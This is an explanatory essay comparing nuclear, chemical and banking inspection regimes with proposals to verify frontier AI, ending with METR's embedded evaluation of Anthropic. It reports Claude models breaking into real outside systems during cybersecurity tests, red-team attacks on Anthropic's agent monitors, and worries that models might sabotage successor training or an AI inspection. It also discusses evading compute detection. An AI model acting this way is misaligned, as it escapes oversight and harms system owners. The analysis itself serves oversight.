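The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) accept inspections voluntarily and only at selected facilities. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that they can also withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the agency checks only particular facilities and materials there. The US and Israel, which bombed Iran's nuclear sites, are therefore both inspected only in part.

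There are practical reasons to inspect the nuclear powers less. The agency inspects to find out whether a country is secretly making a bomb, and there is little need to check that in a country that openly has thousands. Its inspectors' time is also limited. Karlsruhe, a small plant in a country without nuclear weapons, needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock, and doing the same at every large American or Russian plant would be very expensive.

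But inspections also have commercial costs. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the United States and Britain offered to accept some inspections partly to reassure them. Similarly, in 2004 Brazil hid much of its enrichment plant at Resende behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, before reaching an agreement with the agency later that year. Brazil had given up its military programme years before, so a refusal to show everything isn't good evidence of cheating, but it makes it harder for inspectors to tell a company protecting a trade secret from a government hiding a weapons programme.

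The inequality also makes detection harder, because states can cite it as a reason to refuse the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. A government with a secret programme can make the same argument, and the agency then has to rely on the older kind of agreement that failed in Iraq.

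## Inspection without a countable material: chemicals, biology and AI computing

Nuclear inspectors look for materials that are rare, radioactive and necessary for a bomb. Chemical and biological weapons can be made with the same ingredients and equipment as pesticides and vaccines, so finding those in a factory proves little. Frontier AI falls in between, because training a model takes thousands of specialised chips, which an inspector could count, but those chips also have many harmless uses.

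### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, check the civilian chemical industry. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Countries must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

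By August 2025 inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industry in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). In Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero collects information from about 350 organisations a year and sends declarations to The Hague, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Inspectors came five times in 2025 and left no issues unresolved. Three of the visits were to plants making unlisted organic chemicals, which 66 British organisations had declared. At the past decade's average of four such visits a year, inspectors would need more than 16 years to visit each of these organisations once.

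On these visits, inspectors check whether a plant makes what its owner declared. The treaty also lets any member country demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site in any other member country, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. On paper, this power is stronger than the IAEA's special inspection, but no country has ever used it.

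Syria was the obvious case for a challenge inspection. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It also documented many chemical attacks after Syria joined and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces. After an attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. Syria might have cleaned up the sites before inspectors arrived, but obstructing the inspectors would have been further evidence against it.

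Governments seem to avoid the challenge inspection because, like the IAEA's special inspection, it amounts to an accusation. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that countries don't invoke the right when a great power backs the suspect. Russia, Syria's ally, couldn't have blocked an inspection on its own, but it could have retaliated against the accuser. A search that found nothing would also have appeared to clear Syria. Countries have instead asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions, which it has sent to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. The right to a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it didn't stop Syria from cheating.

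Practical problems might also hinder a request. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that 51 countries had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and that 20 had given incomplete visa information or none.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret weapons programme. In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol that would have made countries declare certain laboratories and admit inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

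American officials said the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The drug industry had already lobbied against the protocol in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

Biology supports the first objection, that inspections would miss cheats. A few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so an inspector can't define a significant quantity and check whether that much has gone missing. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. More intrusive inspections would have caught more cheats, but they would also have strengthened the second objection by exposing more secrets.

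### The arithmetic of a training run

Chips are the nearest thing in AI to plutonium. Regulators often measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, and 10²⁶ has been a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

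**10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days**

The run takes proportionally longer with fewer chips. The table's last column uses estimates from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) for a site that nobody is trying to hide.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Power needed | Visibility to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW | High |
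| 10,000 | 9½ months | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, from large cooling equipment on a small building |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW | Poor, because the cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | 79 years | 0.1 MW | None, because everything fits in a shipping container |

A developer with too few chips for satellites to detect would need years to train its model, which would be obsolete by then. But the time needed depends on where a treaty sets the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements, whose bans start at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁴, a developer with 1,000 chips could break the ban in 29 days.

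The estimate that satellites can find sites down to 10 MW also rests on a single analysis, in which a program for classifying data centres found every site above that size and missed the four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### What an inspector could infer

Sales records give a first estimate of who could carry out a large run. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained, ten times as many as in the example cluster. But chips, unlike the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, are whole objects from a handful of manufacturers, so better records could account for most of the unexplained ones.

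Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips are where the records place them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists visits and video tours that an auditor directs remotely. It also includes a new idea, which is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips. If a tenth of a buyer's chips had gone to a smuggler, a request for 30 chosen at random would include at least one missing chip 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). A buyer who passed this test could still be using the chips for a forbidden purpose.

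An inspector can estimate roughly how hard a site is working from its power use. A training cluster draws a large, steady load, but so does a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW, enough for about ten million H100s. A data centre that answers users' questions can also draw as much power as one that trains a model.

To tell these uses apart, an inspector needs the site's logs, which record each job, the number of chips it used and how long it ran. The inspector could then compare the declared jobs with the chips' total capacity, as in material accountancy. In 30 days, 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ operations. If the declared jobs add up to only 90% of that, 10²⁵ operations are unaccounted for, ten times the strictest of the four proposed limits. The gap could be innocent, because chips spend time waiting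 for data or broken down, and a chip can draw a lot of power while doing little useful work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes predicting the power that a given job should use as still an open research problem.

Logs can also be false. One check is to repeat a short stretch of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust and see whether the result matches. Baker and colleagues combine this with five other layers of verification: security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They believe each layer could eventually verify compliance alone. The three that rely on people could start soon, but their success depends on whether somebody talks. Without much more research, a cheat could probably get round the three technical layers. *Hardware-Level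 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes visits to data centres as feasible today, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### What escapes a count of chips

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If an improvement cuts the requirement tenfold, 10,000 chips can complete in 29 days a training run that used to need 100,000. After a second such improvement, 1,000 chips would be enough, and they would probably be too few to detect by satellite. A treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold, which would cover more companies and universities each time.

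Much of the research behind these improvements uses too little computing power to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study that found researchers had developed about half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to detect.

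Copying a model is even easier to hide. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with access can copy as a file. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less, but copying a model leaves the original in place and no chips missing. The thief also avoids the expensive training run that inspectors were watching for, and running a few copies of the model takes far fewer chips than training it.

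Chip counts also don't reveal changes in how developers use declared computing. A company could truthfully tell inspectors that a cluster is only running finished models, while those models do AI research that leads to a more dangerous successor. A rule that covers only training runs would permit this use.

### An agency for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set common standards for frontier training runs and check that countries enforce them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology's benefits. Only countries that met the standards could buy the most advanced chips in large quantities. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that lost access would soon fall behind. This would give the agency leverage that the IAEA lacks in Iran.

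The plan would begin with government institutes testing models and end with trial inspections of data centres. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies and probably to exclude China, partly because of fears of espionage. Without China, the agency could still hold its members to a common standard, but it couldn't reassure them about their main rival. Its control over chips would also weaken as China learned to make more of its own, which Belfield thinks would take years if not decades.

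Baker, whose earlier study of nuclear arms control was mainly contract work for OpenAI, also recommends starting small. The IAEA's first inspections covered little more than research reactors, and governments accepted stronger ones as they gained experience. Baker found that the agency could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, while changes that national parliaments had to ratify took years longer. An AI treaty should therefore give its inspectors flexible powers from the start. This advice seems even more important for AI than for nuclear power, because computing thresholds can quickly become outdated.

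Some of the IAEA's work needs no treaty. Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a whole country. The most practical is a database of news, scientific papers, company announcements and shipping records, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version is updated twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Krawec rates voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible and compulsory lists of data centre hardware as least feasible, because no body has the power to demand them. A public database could reveal contradictions in a company's account, but someone with a right of entry would have to investigate them.

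### Whose inspectors?

Past treaties give some idea of who might do the inspecting. A dataset at Uppsala University covers 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements made between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, or 95%. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other under 53% of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty inspected under 26%, and existing outside bodies inspected under 21%.

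Under the bilateral Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked the vehicles that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The 95% is a share of mechanisms, not of treaties, so one treaty with many provisions can greatly affect it. It also reflects what governments agreed to, which may not be what worked best. International bodies are responsible for nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation, but the chemical treaty shows that a right to challenge can mean little in practice.

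The two teams that analysed the data for Uppsala disagreed. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral inspection won't be enough and want a new international body to monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. An unexplained surge in computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This would fix the main weakness of the chemical treaty, but false alarms could be common because computing use also surges for ordinary reasons, such as a popular new product.

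An international body would also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier AI companies. The OPCW makes staffing harder by limiting most inspectors to seven years, and in 2024 its members had to let it rehire former ones.

### Inspecting the whole laboratory

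The most intrusive proposal would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, calls this whole-lab inspection. Inspectors could walk around offices and data centres and question employees. They could also read, but not change, the company's code, internal messages, work logs and records of computing use. Companies already collect most of this material, and AI systems could search it for signs of a violation.

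Such access would reveal much of what counting chips misses. Inspectors could see that a job labelled as customer service was really research, or that a company was letting AI agents design their own successors. They could also measure how much more capable a model had become after more training. This requires no new technology, so two governments that wanted a slowdown could start without waiting for secure chips.

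The weak point of inspection is AI development outside the inspected companies. AI Frontiers relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find secret projects, and these work best for large clusters. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, would add international search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers. By one rough estimate, tens of thousands of people might have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that interviews and tips could cover a useful share of them. But interviews and tips would become less effective as AI systems took over the research, because software can't report a secret project as a worried employee can.

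### The theft of secrets

The main objection to foreign inspectors, which American drug companies also raised in the 1990s, is that they could learn a company's secrets. The AI company with the best methods has the most to lose, because an inspector who can read its code can learn how to build its models, and may also discover how to break into its systems and steal the weights.

AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking. Employees change jobs and publish research, and a determined government can bribe staff or hack the company's network. This weakens the objection, but an inspector would still have legal and continuous access to nearly everything, while a spy risks arrest for fragments. Stolen methods could also help a country catch up quickly if an agreement broke down, so the leading country has a reason to refuse one.

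Nuclear arms control is a more encouraging example. Baker describes inspections in which soft covers over the front of a missile let Russian and American inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Other precautions include escorts for inspectors and cameras that don't transmit live pictures. In 1998 the IAEA said there had been no substantiated leak of its safeguards information since 1970. The agency was judging its own record, and successful spying might go undetected, but governments were evidently satisfied enough to keep admitting inspectors.

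How well these precautions would carry over depends on the rule that inspectors are enforcing. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, they need to know how many chips a company has and what the chips are doing in total. They could learn much of this without reading the code, just as an inspector can count warheads under a cover. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of research, they would have to examine the algorithms themselves, which are the secrets the precautions are meant to protect.

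An AI reviewer might solve this by reading the code and reporting only violations. Scher points out that inspectors would have to be sure that the reviewer saw all the relevant code, that nobody could trick it, and that it wasn't sabotaging the inspection. Until they can be, companies will accept a treaty that limits the amount of computing much more readily than one that restricts research, but better algorithms will make the computing limit obsolete sooner.

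## Inspectors stationed on site: reactors, banks and AI companies

American regulators station inspectors permanently at nuclear plants and supervise the largest banks almost as closely. Domestic inspectors raise less fear of espionage than Chinese inspectors in an American AI company would. The usual worry about domestic inspectors is that they will start to think like a company's staff after years of working alongside them. In October 2026 Anthropic let in a team of outside evaluators on terms that resemble a resident inspector's in some ways, although no law required it to.

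### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Until the late 1970s, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors worked from regional offices and visited each plant periodically. They spent much of each visit reading the operator's records and saw little of how the staff ran the reactor day to day. In 1978 the agency began stationing inspectors at some plants full time. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it extended the practice to every operating plant, and each site now has at least two resident inspectors.

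Federal rules give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation checks. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The operator must also provide a rent-free office; the rules suggest 250 square feet.

A resident inspector often starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking about alarms or equipment that is out of service. The resident may then sit in on the managers' morning meeting, watch a pump test, or walk the length of a cooling system to check that the valves are in the right position. Residents also read the reports that workers file when they find something wrong. A plant can produce thousands of these a year, so inspectors have to choose which to follow up. Specialists from the regional office visit to examine subjects such as fire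 protection and radiation.

The NRC normally limits a resident inspector to seven years at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Residents can't own shares in the operator, and they spend some time inspecting other plants for comparison. But the seven-year limit also means that a plant loses inspectors who have spent a long time learning how it works.

When inspectors find a fault that the operator should have prevented, the NRC grades it by how much it raised the risk of damage to the reactor's core:

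**Added risk = rise in the yearly chance of core damage × share of the year the fault lasted**

| Grade | Added yearly chance of core damage | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Under 1 in a million | Very low |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Substantial |
| Red | Over 1 in 10,000 | High |

Suppose a backup cooling pump is broken for 30 days, and its loss raises the yearly chance of core damage by 6 in 100,000. The added risk is 0.00006 × 30/365, or about 5 in a million, so the finding is white. The NRC uses separate guidance to grade problems that don't fit this calculation, such as weak emergency planning. Most findings are green, and the operator only has to correct them, but anything worse brings more inspection.

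An inspector has to recognise a fault before anyone can grade it. The NRC can use the grades to compare a faulty valve in Ohio with a faulty generator in Texas, but nobody can yet compare two flaws in AI models this way.

The system is now being revised. A 2024 law told the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect plants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, including revising its oversight of reactors to remove unnecessary burdens. The best-known failure of the resident programme happened at a plant that the NRC thought had a good record, though operators have long argued that such plants need less inspection.

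### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes on top of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the vessel's steel lid. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked from a crack and eaten through about 17 cm of steel over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and its safety would have depended on the emergency pumps.

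Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that they had known about boric acid deposits on the lid and about air filters that kept clogging with the same substance. Some of these filters normally needed changing about once a month, but by late 2001 workers were changing them every day or two. The inspectors didn't realise these signs could point to serious corrosion, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised the danger. Many engineers at the time believed boric acid would stay dry on such a hot surface and do little harm.

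More access would not have helped the resident inspectors much, because they already had the important clues. They needed someone who knew what a clogged filter could mean. Resident inspectors have to be generalists, and someone who sees a slow change every day may find it less striking than a visitor would.

The operator, FirstEnergy, also misled the NRC about how well the company had examined the lid. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had made false statements. The NRC had given the plant good marks for years and had therefore inspected it less.

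Officials at headquarters also made a mistake. In August 2001 the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about cracks like these, and it wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect for them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that they did so in large part to spare the company expense. The officials who made that decision didn't work at the plant or see its staff every day, so regulators can evidently defer to a company even when they aren't stationed on site.

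### Permanent supervisors at large banks

Bank supervisors examine documents and decisions more than equipment. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important banking groups. They read daily and weekly reports on the bank's risks, can demand almost any internal document, and meet managers and directors regularly. They can also ask a manager how he satisfied himself that a particular decision was sound, a question no standard form would include. Another American regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keeps staff in the large banks' offices, while British supervisors mostly work from their own.

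After the financial crisis, William Dudley, the new head of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent it. Beim interviewed the staff and reported in August 2009. They said people there waited for consensus and were afraid to contradict their superiors. They also described deference to the banks, which examiners relied on for information. One employee had noticed this deference within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up, even if some of them proved disruptive.

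Interviews can't show how many bad decisions this deference caused, and people looking back on a disaster may exaggerate the signs of it. But the staff had little to gain by criticising their own employer. The New York Fed then hired more outside specialists. One of them, Carmen Segarra, secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations while examining Goldman Sachs, and lost her job in 2012 after seven months. She said her superiors had wanted her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied that this was why it fired her, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without ruling on the facts.

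Examiners had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023, though it had not yet taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. According to Michael Barr's review for the Federal Reserve, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2021, supervisors identified serious flaws in how it prepared for large withdrawals but still rated it satisfactory. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

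Barr concluded that the supervisors kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus when they should have forced the bank to act. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Barr had taken charge of supervision only in 2022, so he had an interest in blaming an earlier change of policy. Congress's audit office, which had no such interest, also found that the Federal Reserve had been too slow to escalate.

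Depositors knew nothing about the 31 findings, because the law keeps such findings confidential. An examiner who publishes one can face prosecution. Confidentiality makes it easier for banks to be frank, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when supervisors repeat the same criticism year after year.

The Federal Reserve has since moved towards lighter supervision. In autumn 2025 Michelle Bowman told examiners to concentrate on serious financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork, and planned to cut the supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026. Raising fewer trivial findings could help examiners press the important ones. But until the day of the run, the criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank's management and planning would have looked procedural.

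### Is the desk important?

Some people who want permanent supervision of AI developers think the image of an inspector with a desk in the company's office is misleading. They argue that supervision works in banking and nuclear power because the same people follow one company continuously and can demand any information they consider relevant. Where they sit is a practical matter. A nuclear inspector has to see pipes and valves, but an AI developer's evidence is nearly all digital, so an evaluator could read most of it remotely. The main exception might be studying a model's internals, since the company wouldn't want the weights to leave its premises.

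Continuous supervision matters for AI because developers concentrate their testing around a model's release, when the model may already have been doing research inside the company for months. During those months it could be stolen or could sabotage the training of its successor, and an inspector who came only for the release would be too late. Broad information rights also make supervision harder to game, because a company can prepare for a fixed list of questions but not for an inspector who may ask about anything. Continuous supervision is expensive, but perhaps only three to six American companies train frontier models.

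The argument is persuasive about the limits of stationing inspectors on site, but it is less clear that information rights make up for them. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had the clues, and the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had written the problems down. An inspector at an AI company would need to understand odd behaviour in a technology that even its makers understand poorly, and then be willing to act on an uncertain judgement. No inspector can read everything a large company produces, so all of them depend partly on what the company collects and sorts for them. Discretion over what to request also makes deference to the company more dangerous, because a friendly inspector can choose not to ask for information.

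### The terms at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and called for every other frontier developer to do the same. He wanted the evaluators to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He saw this as the way to make any promise to slow down verifiable. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

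On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company computers and a place to work. They could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But the company can still require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

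This authority is a redaction right, a developer's contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. It is in tension with the September promise of no editorial control, because a company that can't change a conclusion can still remove the evidence for it. Readers then have to accept the conclusion on trust.

Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and that they should hold no shares in the company. It is also working with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. More expertise would also have helped the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

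Amodei's comparison with banking is accurate about where the evaluators sit. It is misleading about their powers, as the table shows.

| | Resident inspectors | Federal Reserve bank teams | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basis of access** | Federal rules | Federal law | Anthropic's invitation |
| **People** | At least two per site | 15–20 per major bank in 2014 | Six |
| **Publication** | Most inspection reports | Almost nothing about a particular bank | Conclusions, and evidence that Anthropic doesn't redact |
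| **Who can end the access** | The government | The government | Anthropic |

A bank examiner can demand documents but can't tell the public what is in them. METR can't force Anthropic to hand anything over, but it can tell the public what it thinks, which makes its arrangement more useful to a reader who wants to know about a particular company's risks. The arrangement is much less useful for making the company change course.

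### An incident Anthropic's own search missed

One of the clearest benefits of outside access came before METR's staff moved in, though it involved a problem that Anthropic had found itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 test transcripts.

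In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

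Having to prepare records for an outsider can evidently make a company examine them more closely. Nuclear operators and banks also tend to put things in order before an inspection. But until August, anyone who relied on Anthropic's selection of transcripts would have missed the fourth incident too. Anthropic had just disclosed three incidents, so it had no apparent reason to hide another. An evaluator who can search the company's systems independently, as the embedded team should be able to, is better protected against such mistakes.

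Short visits with deep access have also been productive. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR says was similarly successful. Both exercises fit the view that access to systems matters more than a permanent presence on site, though a visitor who leaves after three weeks can't see whether the company repaired the flaws properly or introduced new ones.

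### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of these reports follow a pattern. It usually accepts Anthropic's conclusion and criticises the argument for it.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report didn't adequately support this. The staff survey central to the argument was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The company had considered what would happen if AI automated research completely, but not that AI might greatly speed up research before then. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

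Anthropic planned revisions in response, and METR reviewed those too. METR published both versions of its review and told readers to refer to the first, which described the report as METR first received it. This was sensible, because with only the updated review, the public might never have learned how weak the first argument was.

In October METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing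 some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

If the risk is low because the models are weak, the reassurance lasts only until a stronger model arrives, but it might last longer if training and monitoring keep the models safe.

The October review came out five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, but it wasn't the team's work. METR had begun it under an older arrangement, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method, but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a harsh review that it could have vetoed. Even so, evaluators who know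 about a veto may soften a draft before the company sees it, and a statement about redactions wouldn't reveal that.

### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR's most ambitious assessment, published on November 5, examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change came from AI doing part of the work. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with its researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of the access period came before the October announcement, so the assessment only partly tests the embedded arrangement.

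Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that software can grade. The team wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines the results of many capability tests into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's range for that estimate, 1.5 to 2.8, is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how difficult the tasks are relative to each other. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to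 2.9.

METR had other reasons for settling on about two, some of which aren't public. Newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. But Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2. This guess is less certain than the estimate of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

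METR could read the private version of Anthropic's August report, which let it check the company's honesty with the public. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

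The public sentence therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close and how uncertain that guess was. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

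No outsider could have discovered this gap from public documents, which is the best argument so far for letting evaluators see what a company's managers see. However, the impression that the company gave in August was not corrected until November. If research was moving at twice its old speed, Anthropic made as much progress in those three months as it would previously have made in about six.

### What Anthropic removed

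Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

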